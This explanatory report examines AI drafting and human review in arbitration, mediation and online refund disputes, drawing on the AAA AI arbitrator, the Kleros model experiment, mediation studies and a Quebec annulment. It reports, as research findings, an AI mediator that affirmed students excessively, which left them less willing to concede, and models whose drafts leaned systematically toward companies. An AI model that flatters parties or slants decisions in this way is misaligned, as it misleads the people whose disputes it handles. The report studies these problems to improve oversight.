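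## Dividing the work in arbitration, mediation and online disputes

The Los Angeles assistant gives a reviewer seven small answers to check, whereas the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts the whole decision. The AI arbitrator opened for cases in November 2025 and takes only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing. Both parties must agree to use it, and if either refuses, a human arbitrator handles the case as usual.

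### From submissions to a signed award

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra drainage work. The site manager ordered the work by telephone, but the contract says that extra work needs a written order, so the main contractor won't pay. If both agree to use the AI arbitrator, the case goes through the stages set out in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. Each party submits a position statement with its evidence and legal authorities.
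2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The AI writes a fuller summary of the case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit and then analyses them. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises where necessary, signs and issues.

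The parties never see the analysis in stage 4 or the draft award.

Asking the parties to check the summaries is probably the best safeguard here, because nobody knows the case better or has more reason to read carefully. If the AI leaves out the telephone call, the subcontractor will notice. But the outcome depends on whether the call can outweigh the clause about written orders. The AI deals with that in its analysis, where only the arbitrator can catch a mistake.

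The arbitrator can intervene at several stages, which is better than only signing at the end. However, no published stage requires the arbitrator to form a view before reading the AI's analysis. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators could end up reviewing an algorithm's output rather than deciding cases independently. Much of the promised saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each file, which leaves them less time to notice errors in the draft.

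The American Arbitration Association trained its AI on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports more than 1,500 awards, while Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), report about 1,400 cases decided on documents alone. These awards show how arbitrators reason about building contracts, but few courts will have checked whether they were right, since the grounds for challenging an award are so narrow. If past arbitrators usually enforced clauses requiring written orders even when a manager had ordered the work by telephone, the AI's drafts will probably do the same. Gorer adds that awards are often confidential, so the training data may be incomplete or selective. Confidentiality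 also makes it hard for outsiders to check the awards for such patterns.

### Savings without a track record

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator delivers decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster and at 35 to 45 per cent lower cost. These figures seem to come from tests rather than real cases. The AAA published almost the same ones before the launch as results of "early testing", and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026. The AAA also told Akin Gump, a law firm, that it expected awards in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save between 25 and 60 per cent of the time, which doesn't quite match the advertised 20 to 25 per cent.

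The AAA's AI arbitrator has had a slow start, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers interested in the tool but reluctant to be the first to try it. A party that owes money may also have little reason to want a faster award.

The American Arbitration Association had promised to extend its AI arbitrator to other industries, other kinds of dispute and larger claims during 2026. In June 2026 it still advertised the tool for two-party construction cases decided on documents, and its *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* said only that the future "may include" more dispute types. The association does not appear to have announced a wider scope or the number of awards since then.

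It also doesn't appear to have published any comparison of accuracy or fairness. In February 2026, Akin Gump was still waiting for reliable data on the quality of awards. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a study by the American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. People who trust AI are also more likely to use it, so the finding isn't evidence that the awards are good.

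Bates and Torres-Fowler suggest that companies with many disputes run a controlled trial and measure time, cost and quality, including how often losing parties challenge the award. Without such a trial, comparing AI-assisted cases with ordinary ones would mislead, because parties will probably choose the tool for their simplest disputes. The association could run a better test using closed files from its archive that it didn't use for training. Experienced arbitrators would label the right result in each file, and the association would then compare new arbitrators working alone, the AI's unedited drafts, and arbitrators working with those drafts. Agreement with the original award would be a poor measure, since the AI was trained on similar awards.

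The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to show one party how an arbitrator might decide its case. This could help a small firm avoid bringing a hopeless claim. But a contractor with forty disputes a year could gain more from it than a subcontractor with one, which would add to the advantages repeat players already have.

### Ninety-nine disputes and three models

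An experiment on another platform suggests how much can depend on the model that writes the draft. Kleros settles online disputes with panels of jurors recruited from the public and selected at random. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kleros for some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean gave 99 of these disputes to language models, with the same decision rules that the human jurors had received, and describe the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

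| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude gave the same answer in 88 of the 99 disputes. Of the 11 outcomes that changed, ten switched from favouring the consumer to favouring the company, and one switched the other way. If the changes were random variation between runs, they should have split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1 per cent of the time.

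Ast and colleagues trace the change to the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses if the evidence is unclear. In one dispute, a customer challenged a payment of about 60 dollars on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication record linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled for Lemon because the customer hadn't proved that Lemon was at fault.

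The experiment had no labelled correct answers, so it can't show which version was more accurate. Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors' results than ChatGPT did, but the jurors may have been too generous. Opus 4.8 applied its rule more consistently, but that rule may be unfair, since a customer can hardly produce a log that only the exchange keeps. The decision rules seem not to have specified who had to prove what, and each version filled the gap differently. A platform can avoid some of these differences by specifying this in its rules.

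All three researchers have an interest in Kleros. Ast founded it and is its chief executive, George is its director of research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend large, randomly chosen panels of models, much like the panels of people Kleros already uses. Their ties to Kleros are a reason for caution about this recommendation, but less so about the counts, because they have made the data available for others to check. A bigger limitation is that all 99 disputes involve one company, so the same models might lean differently elsewhere.

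### Why a signature does not remove a lean

None of these models had a human reviewer. In a process like the AI arbitrator's, a person reads every draft before it takes effect. This review works well for mistakes that the person can check against the file, such as a wrong payment date. A lean towards the company is harder to correct when it comes from a strict view of the burden of proof, because a reasonable arbitrator could have written the same draft.

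Suppose a payment company has 1,000 refund disputes in which the evidence could support either side. Reviewers deciding alone would grant 500 refunds. A model drafts decisions that grant only 300 of those refunds and refuse the other 700 claims, so the reviewers see 200 refusals they wouldn't have written. They rewrite the 50 that seem clearly wrong and sign the other 150, because the reasoning is sound enough and rewriting takes time. Buyers now win 350 disputes instead of 500.

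If 20 reviewers share the work, each has signed only seven or eight such refusals among 50 files. No single decision looks wrong, and none of the reviewers has seen enough cases to notice the pattern. Without the model's drafts, the reviewers' own biases, some towards buyers and some towards shops, would partly have cancelled out across the company's cases, but the model's bias goes in the same direction in every draft.

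A lean toward one side is therefore hard to find by auditing individual awards. After a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect such reliance in an award that contains no invented sources. The company can look for a lean by tracking, over many cases, how often each side wins and how often reviewers change drafts in each side's favour.

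### Panels, disclosure and retesting

Ast and colleagues propose deciding each case with a panel of several models, perhaps dozens, since models are cheap to run. A panel should even out the quirks of any single model. But it can't remove a bias that most of its members share, which is also why Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent errors.

A majority vote among models doesn't produce a neutral result. Suppose the three models in the table had voted as a panel. The two versions of Claude both found for the consumer in only four disputes, and in 11 others one of them did. ChatGPT found for the consumer three times in all, so it could have tipped at most three of those 11. The panel would have given consumers between four and seven wins, far fewer than Opus 4.7's 14, though the panel's number may or may not be the right one.

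Disagreement within a panel may be more useful than its vote. If the platform had run both versions of Claude and sent a reviewer only the disputes on which they differed, the reviewer would have seen 11 files instead of 99, including the dispute over the dormant card. This method would still miss mistakes that both versions made, so the reviewer should also decide a random sample of the other 88.

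The parties should also know which model and version produced the draft in their case, so that they can object and others can test the same version. But disclosure alone could make matters worse, because the company usually writes the contract and, if it knows which model favours companies, can name that model in the disputes clause. Someone else should therefore choose the model. Ast and colleagues suggest lists of approved models and a procedure for challenging one, like the existing ones for arbitrators.

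Even a fair choice may not last, because developers release new versions on their own schedule. A platform can keep a set of closed disputes, run each new version on all of them before adopting it, and count how many outcomes change in each direction. With 99 disputes, only a very lopsided split would stand out from chance. With 1,000 disputes and the same rate of change, about 110 outcomes would differ, and a split of 67 to 43 would be unlikely to occur by chance. The platform should look at the changed cases before deciding whether the new version is better or worse, because a lopsided change might correct a bias in the old version.

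Changes to the procedure also call for retesting the AI. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the AAA began letting respondents file a reply supporting a counterclaim, and that the AI then summarises this reply. This seems fair, but it changes what the AI reads before drafting. After a large change, the platform should also have reviewers decide some test files using the new drafts, since testing the AI alone can't show how much of any bias in the drafts the reviewers correct.

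### Mediation, where the parties decide

Mediation produces no verdict to label as right or wrong, and the parties can reject whatever the AI suggests. Researchers therefore measure whether people reach agreement, how much each side gets of what it wanted, and how the process felt. These measures are useful, but they don't show whether a settlement is fair. For example, a tenant might agree to accept half of a deposit that the landlord clearly owes in full.

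The AI has least influence on the substance when it only helps with wording. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each heated political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. This suggests that an AI can improve the tone of a dispute without pushing anyone to give in, although the people in the study had no money at stake.

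*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) can rephrase the parties' messages and draft a message for the mediator, who edits it or sends it as it is. The draft reflects an interpretation of what the parties have said, so a mediator who relies on it may stop reading their messages closely.

Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of drafting in *Robots in the Middle*, the experiment mentioned at the start, in which evaluators rated the model's messages at least as good as human ones in 84 per cent of cases. They wrote 50 short disputes, and for each one a person and GPT-4o separately chose up to three kinds of intervention, such as calming the discussion or suggesting a break. The two did about equally well at this, with evaluators preferring the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, and nine ties. GPT-4o then wrote its messages using the kinds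 of intervention that the person had chosen, so the 84 per cent figure applies to a division of work in which a person picks the approach and the model writes the message.

The people in this experiment were the researchers themselves, and none had experience as mediators. They sometimes misread the dispute or took sides, and evaluators marked them down for it. In one dispute, B had posted a picture of A on social media and refused to delete it. The human message told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal, while GPT-4o's message suggested that B replace it with a picture they would both find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is more tactful but doesn't mention that the law may be on A's side. The disputes ended with the message, so the experiment can't show which version would have led to a better settlement.

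### Preparing one party before the meeting

Before a mediation, the mediator may talk to each party alone to find out what matters to them and where they could give way. In Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34 per cent skipped this step in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. An AI that does this work may therefore be holding conversations that would not otherwise happen, and it is easier to improve on no conversation than on one with a good mediator.

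*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students prepared for an imaginary argument with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent 8 to 10 minutes talking to the system, which was built on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked to a mediator. One part of the system inferred the student's preferences, another held the conversation, a third checked each message before it went out, and a fourth wrote a report for the mediator who would lead the later meeting.

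Trust and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 points against 0.95 for the mediators. But it also agreed with them too much, with affirmation in about 37 per cent of its messages compared with 19 per cent of the mediators'. Students have less to trade when they care more about every issue, and those who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale). Those who had talked to a mediator rated them as less important (−0.36).

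The system's message check rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages, because each friendly remark was harmless by itself. An arbitrator has the same difficulty with a slant in the drafts. In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and affirm less, and they tightened the check. Affirmation fell to 17 per cent. The students' trust in the AI no longer rose significantly, although that could be chance with so few people. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether these students became more flexible, so it isn't clear whether less flattery solved the problem. None of the students went on to a real negotiation.

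This division is attractive because the mediator still leads the meeting, and the AI can prepare every party at the same time. The weak point is the report, because if it wrongly records that a party doesn't mind about guests, the mediator may propose a trade that offends that party. Showing each party their own report first, as the AAA does with its summaries, would be an easy precaution.

### Steering a live dispute

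Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, let an AI intervene during an argument. In their scenario, a buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The 164 participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played an angry buyer. Hale and Gratch randomly assigned each participant an AI mediator, a human mediator recruited online or no mediator.

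The AI mediator consisted of two models. A small model read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to the parties. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how each side had divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
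| Ended without agreement | 47% | 54% | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Confirming a true gap of 11 points between the AI and human mediators would take more than 300 disputes in each group.

The results for the conversations themselves are clearer. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not change significantly after a human intervened. However, the emotions were rated by another language model. Its ratings of anger agreed moderately well with people's, but its ratings of fear, which also counted as negative, hardly agreed at all.

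The AI also took 38 per cent of its opportunities to suggest trade-offs, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey at their own cost for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews. Human mediators more often just said that each side would have to compromise. When the two sides cared about different things, so that there was more to trade, sellers got more of what they wanted with the AI than with a human mediator. The combined gain for both sides was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

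Professional mediators would probably have done better than these novices, who had read half a page of instructions. The buyer was an AI, so the experiment can't show how two angry people would have responded. The scores also measure how far each side got what it wanted, regardless of what happened, so a seller who sent the wrong jersey can still score well by persuading the buyer to settle for an apology.

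An AI could also advise a human mediator instead of replacing them. Hale and Gratch cite an earlier study in which mediators whose actions were closer to a language model's suggestions got better outcomes. Those mediators hadn't received the suggestions, so a trial is needed to test whether giving mediators the suggestions helps.

### Writing the terms

In the most ambitious arrangement, the AI writes the text that the parties are asked to accept. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tests this after a negotiation, when both sides have agreed on a price but may have left out practical details. In the study, 75 pairs reached an agreement and then received a new proposal from a language model. Both people accepted it in 65 pairs, one did in nine, and neither did in one.

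The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms on matters such as when to pay and who covers the transfer fees. All of the proposals contained terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original agreements. The added terms could prevent a later quarrel, though the acceptance rate doesn't show that they would. The pairs had already settled the hardest question, the price, themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether people would accept an AI's proposal on it.

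The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, is designed to find common ground between people who disagree. One language model drafts statements for a group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the best draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that Tessler and colleagues tested the system on social and political questions with 5,734 UK residents. Participants rated its statements higher than human mediators' on qualities including clarity and fairness. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements.

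*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that people can accept such a statement for the sake of the discussion without believing it. That is often enough for neighbours who need a rule about noise, but it is riskier when one party has a strong legal claim. A system that searches for wording everyone will endorse may settle on "both sides could have communicated better" and leave out that a contractor owes a subcontractor $40,000. The parties can refuse the wording, but someone without a lawyer may take its balanced tone as a sign that their claim was weak.

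### Choosing a division of work

A platform doesn't have to use one arrangement throughout. The AAA could keep its summaries and drafts but ask the arbitrator to read the summaries that the parties have approved, then note a provisional result with a sentence of reasons before seeing the AI's analysis. This would take a few minutes and preserve most of the saving. It would also show how often the arbitrator's view changes after the analysis, and in whose favour. The arbitrator would still depend on the summaries, so the provisional result wouldn't come from a fully independent reading of the file.

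For thousands of small refunds, even that may cost too much, and routing makes more sense. In mediation, it seems safest to start by splitting the work into separate sub-tasks, with the AI preparing the parties or improving the wording and a person handling the proposals. Pooled experiments tentatively support dividing the work, but nobody has compared these four arrangements on the same set of disputes.

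| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, then a person reviews | It saves writing time, and the reviewer can check the draft's facts against the file. | The reviewer signs reasonable drafts that they would not have written, so the model's lean reaches the parties. | Reviewers change few drafts, and one side's share of wins moves after a new version. |
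| Person decides first, then sees the AI's answer | The person's judgement stays independent, and the records show when each side tends to be right. | The person has to read the whole file and may cling to a wrong first answer. | First decisions hardly ever change, even where expert labels favour the AI. |
| Separate sub-tasks | The person has no recommended outcome to follow, and each part is easier to test. | A gap in the AI's timeline or summary carries over into the person's decision. | Parties often correct the summaries, or experts who read the full file reach different results. |
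| Routing by case | People spend their time on the disputes that seem hardest. | The algorithm is confident and wrong, and nobody opens the file. | A person who decides a random sample of the automated cases afresh often disagrees. |

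## Making the human check effective

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator relies on a human arbitrator to catch errors in a draft before signing it. If the person who signs doesn't check the draft, a court can annul the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the legal sources it cited did not exist. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

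In 2019 a care centre called Osman agreed to house adults for a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. No resident arrived until July 2022, and the centre sought about 1.2 million dollars for the empty beds. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such centres, didn't send one until August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

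To do so, he had to decide whether a contract may set such a deadline, because Quebec law doesn't let parties agree on their own limitation period. His analysis cited three court decisions, an article and an earlier arbitration award that all seemed to support the deadline. None of the three decisions exists, and their reference numbers lead to unrelated cases. The article could not be found either, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such award. The arbitrator cited no other legal sources in his own reasoning.

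Sheehan reasoned that the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects only their own opinion. Writing reasons also tests a decision, because, as Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed in an earlier case, decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Sheehan concluded that arbitrators must not delegate the writing of their awards. There was no direct proof that this arbitrator had used AI, but because every source was invented, the judge found it more likely than not that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

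That inference is reasonable but not certain. The arbitrator might have made up his own mind after the hearing and used an AI tool only to find support for his decision. Sheehan answered that a party could still reasonably think a proper check of the sources would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

The judgment allows arbitrators to use researchers, clerks and translators and to consult colleagues, and Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. A wrong reference or an AI-written passage does not automatically invalidate an award. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award.

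### If the sources had been real

The court annulled the award for a reason other than a wrong result. Quebec courts can't review the merits of an award, so even one that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands. The result may have been right, since the Quebec Superior Court pointed to a real decision in which the Court of Appeal had upheld a contract clause requiring a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

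If the AI tool had cited that decision instead of inventing three others, and the arbitrator had signed the draft without reading it, he would have neglected his duty just as badly. By Sheehan's reasoning, he would still have delegated his authority. But the award would probably have survived, because its text would not have shown that he hadn't read the draft, and the losing side would have had to prove what he did during his deliberations, which are secret.

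Invented sources are therefore useful evidence that nobody checked a draft, but they are also the easiest fault to remove, because software can look up every reference before an arbitrator sees it. Removing them also removes the obvious sign of a neglected check, even though the arbitrator may be reading no more carefully than before.

Parties who choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator have agreed to an AI draft, so the drafting alone would hardly breach the agreed procedure. But they have also agreed that a human arbitrator will review the draft, so signing it without a review probably would. They would have the same difficulty proving that no review took place.

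### Catching errors and spoiling good drafts

A reviewer can fail in two opposite ways. Over-reliance leaves wrong drafts as they are, and needless overrides turn right drafts into wrong decisions. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 draft decisions, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Good drafts spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
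| Reviewer A | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| Reviewer B | 100 | 20 | 27 | 107 |
| Reviewer A, better AI | 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |

The drafts contain 100 errors, and a reviewer who signed everything unread would leave them all. Reviewer A removes a third of them. Reviewer B changes 47 drafts but leaves more than 100 errors. Relying too much on the drafts can make a review useless, but only changing correct drafts can make the decisions worse than the drafts were.

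Let N be the number of drafts, W the number that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate) and s the share of good drafts that they spoil. Then

errors left = (1 − c) × W + s × (N − W)

and the review helps only if c × W is greater than s × (N − W). This is Campagner and colleagues' condition for synergy, applied to drafts. Both reviewers in the table spoil 3 per cent of good drafts, so with 100 wrong drafts they need a catch rate above 27 per cent.

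The last row shows what happens when the AI improves. Reviewer A works as before, but there are now only 20 errors to find and 980 good drafts to spoil, so the review raises the number of errors from 20 to 37. At this spoil rate, even a reviewer who caught every wrong draft would add more errors than they removed. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewer A would have to spoil fewer than about 1.2 per cent of good drafts to reduce errors overall. A company that upgrades its AI and keeps the same review may therefore lose part of the benefit.

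### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this situation. They told people that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects because most people know little about them.

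In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave their own estimate, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early language model, for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. People were right 55 per cent of the time before using the AI and 71 per cent afterwards. This is augmentation, but they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always accepted the AI's original answer.

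The published counts can be used to work out how often people relied on the AI too much and how often too little. The AI's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 questions in total. People got 72 of those right and relied on the AI too much in the other 120. For overall accuracy to be 71 per cent, the same people must also have relied on it too little, getting about 100 questions wrong on which the AI was right.

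Even the 72 successes are less impressive than they look. In 20 of them, the AI changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one. In 40 others, people got the AI to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking the question in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent, and current models contradict themselves much less than GPT-3.5 did.

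The second experiment gave people far better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them $17.50 a question and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

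People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without it 74 per cent. The AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and a separate group of ten who did the research without any AI answer scored 73 per cent. Combining the AI's answer with people's own research was therefore about as accurate as tossing a coin to choose between them whenever they disagreed.

People were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If an AI's explanation contains several true statements and one bad step, someone who looks up the true statements finds them confirmed and trusts the conclusion more.

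The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. On some of these questions, the available evidence may mislead people whether or not they have seen the AI's answer. Testing that possibility would require knowing how often people without the AI got those questions right, and ten people are too few to tell. The participants also weren't lawyers or doctors. Two of the ten unaided people scored about 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 who saw the AI's answers, so the choice of checker may matter more than the method of checking.

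### When people follow and when they override

These results seem to conflict with the earlier evidence that pretrial judges and radiologists often rejected advice they would have done better to follow. The difference is probably due to what people had to go on before they saw the advice. Recchia and colleagues' participants started with little better than a guess, while a judge has experience, a view of the defendant and sometimes an aim that the score doesn't reflect. The form of the advice probably matters too. A judge can ignore a number from 1 to 6 without extra work, but an arbitrator who rejects a ten-page draft has to write another.

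Over-reliance therefore seems most likely when the reviewer knows less than the AI, the advice comes as finished prose, and checking it takes longer than accepting it. A new employee who reviews AI-drafted awards all day is in that position. Needless overrides are more likely when an experienced person sees a bare figure, disagreeing has no downside for them, and something vivid in the case draws their attention. But the same reviewer can make both mistakes, as happened in the first experiment and, on a smaller scale, with the Los Angeles law students. A company has to find out which mistake is doing it more harm, because the remedy for one can worsen the other.

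### Deciding first

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an estimate first, but it did little to protect them. In the first experiment, the average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent after the conversation. A first decision can't help much if it is only a guess. It is worth more when it comes from an experienced arbitrator who has read the file, but the arbitrator may then cling to it.

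For people who can't form a view of their own, arguments for both sides may work better. In the first experiment, people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but the study's main test found no significant benefit. The probabilities they gave were also less accurate. A payment company could still try this cheaply by having the model write the best case for and against a refund before the reviewer sees a recommendation.

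### Quick checks and enough time

In the Quebec case, the arbitrator could have discovered the problem in minutes by typing three reference numbers into a database. The assistant in Los Angeles made checking even easier. It linked each answer to the passage that supported it, and its software had already removed any quotation that wasn't in the file. Reviewers there became more accurate, but the trial didn't compare the assistant with a version without links, so the links may not have caused the improvement.

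A link helps only if it leads to the point that decides the case. In the second experiment, experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the points on GPT-4's list were likely to help a non-expert. In the first of two waves, people who had the list did slightly but significantly worse than those who didn't, possibly because it distracted them from better ideas of their own. In the drainage dispute described earlier, the draft should link directly to the clause about written orders and to whatever evidence suggests that the contractor had waived it, because a reviewer gains little from confirming the date of the telephone call.

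Reviewers also need time. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that a heavy mental load makes automation bias worse. But giving people 20 minutes a question didn't stop them from becoming more confident in wrong answers. In the second wave, the researchers offered 15 dollars for each correct answer and let people take longer, but few did. People who had the list were no longer at a disadvantage, but accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent.

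A company that gives its reviewers ten minutes per draft instead of four also pays for 100 more hours of work per 1,000 drafts. It makes sense to spend those hours where a reviewer has knowledge that the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues that had more encouraging results. They found that people had probably beaten the AI largely by answering the questions they already knew and accepting its answers to the rest. This is a good way to review drafts, but it works less well as the models' knowledge grows.

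### Planted errors and a second reader

A company can't see the errors its reviewers miss, but it can measure how often they catch errors by planting drafts it knows are wrong among the ones they review. Recchia and colleagues could tell how often people caught the AI's mistakes only because they knew which quarter of its answers were wrong.

Suppose the company slips 50 wrong drafts into each reviewer's work over a few months. Reviewer A should correct about 30 of them and reviewer B about 10, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The drafts should come from closed disputes, so that the test doesn't keep any buyer waiting for a decision. They should also contain the kinds of mistakes the AI makes. An invented case is easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, so a reviewer who catches every one may still sign every draft that puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Reviewers who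 know about the test may read more carefully, which is a benefit, though it may not last.

Planting errors doesn't measure how many good drafts a reviewer spoils, but the company records every change, so a second reader can check the changed drafts. Reviewer A changed 87 drafts out of 1,000. If the second reader restores 18 of the 27 spoiled drafts and wrongly undoes 6 of the 60 corrections, the number of remaining errors falls from 67 to 55. The second reader should not know which version the AI wrote.

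The second reader should also decide a random sample of the unchanged drafts, using only the file, because if they see the AI's reasoning first, the same bias may affect both readings. This is the best way to discover kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant, but it is a slow way to compare reviewers. To tell reviewer A's error rate of 6.7 per cent from reviewer B's 10.7 per cent, the company would need a random sample of roughly 800 finished decisions from each, compared with 50 planted drafts.

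### What the law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The category also includes systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the result has legal effects for the parties. AI used by a company's internal refund desk may fall outside it.

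Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The rules for this class of high-risk system now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had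 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

The AI Act comes closest of the rules considered here to requiring an effective check, and it identifies over-reliance as a risk. But it regulates the conditions for a good check without setting a minimum catch rate. An organisation could appear to comply by training reviewer B and giving B full authority to reject drafts. The Act also places no comparable emphasis on needless overrides, which made B's review harmful.

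Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article protects individuals, so the buyer in a refund dispute may be able to invoke it, but a shop run by a company can't.

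Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement avoids the rule only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A token gesture doesn't count, which is a stricter reading than the word "solely" suggests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A reviewer who nearly always signs may therefore not be enough to take a process outside Article 22. Even so, the test is whether a person has a real influence on the decision, and reviewer B has plenty of influence.

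India may soon have more detailed rules for its courts. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* were published for comment in June and had not been finalised by mid-September, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. The draft covers courts, tribunals and statutory commissions, but not private arbitration. It bans risk scores for bail and for judging whether a witness is credible. It also bans AI systems from adjudicating without a "human in the loop", which it defines as mandatory human review, supervision and verification. AI output on how to decide a case is advisory, and the judge must evaluate it independently.

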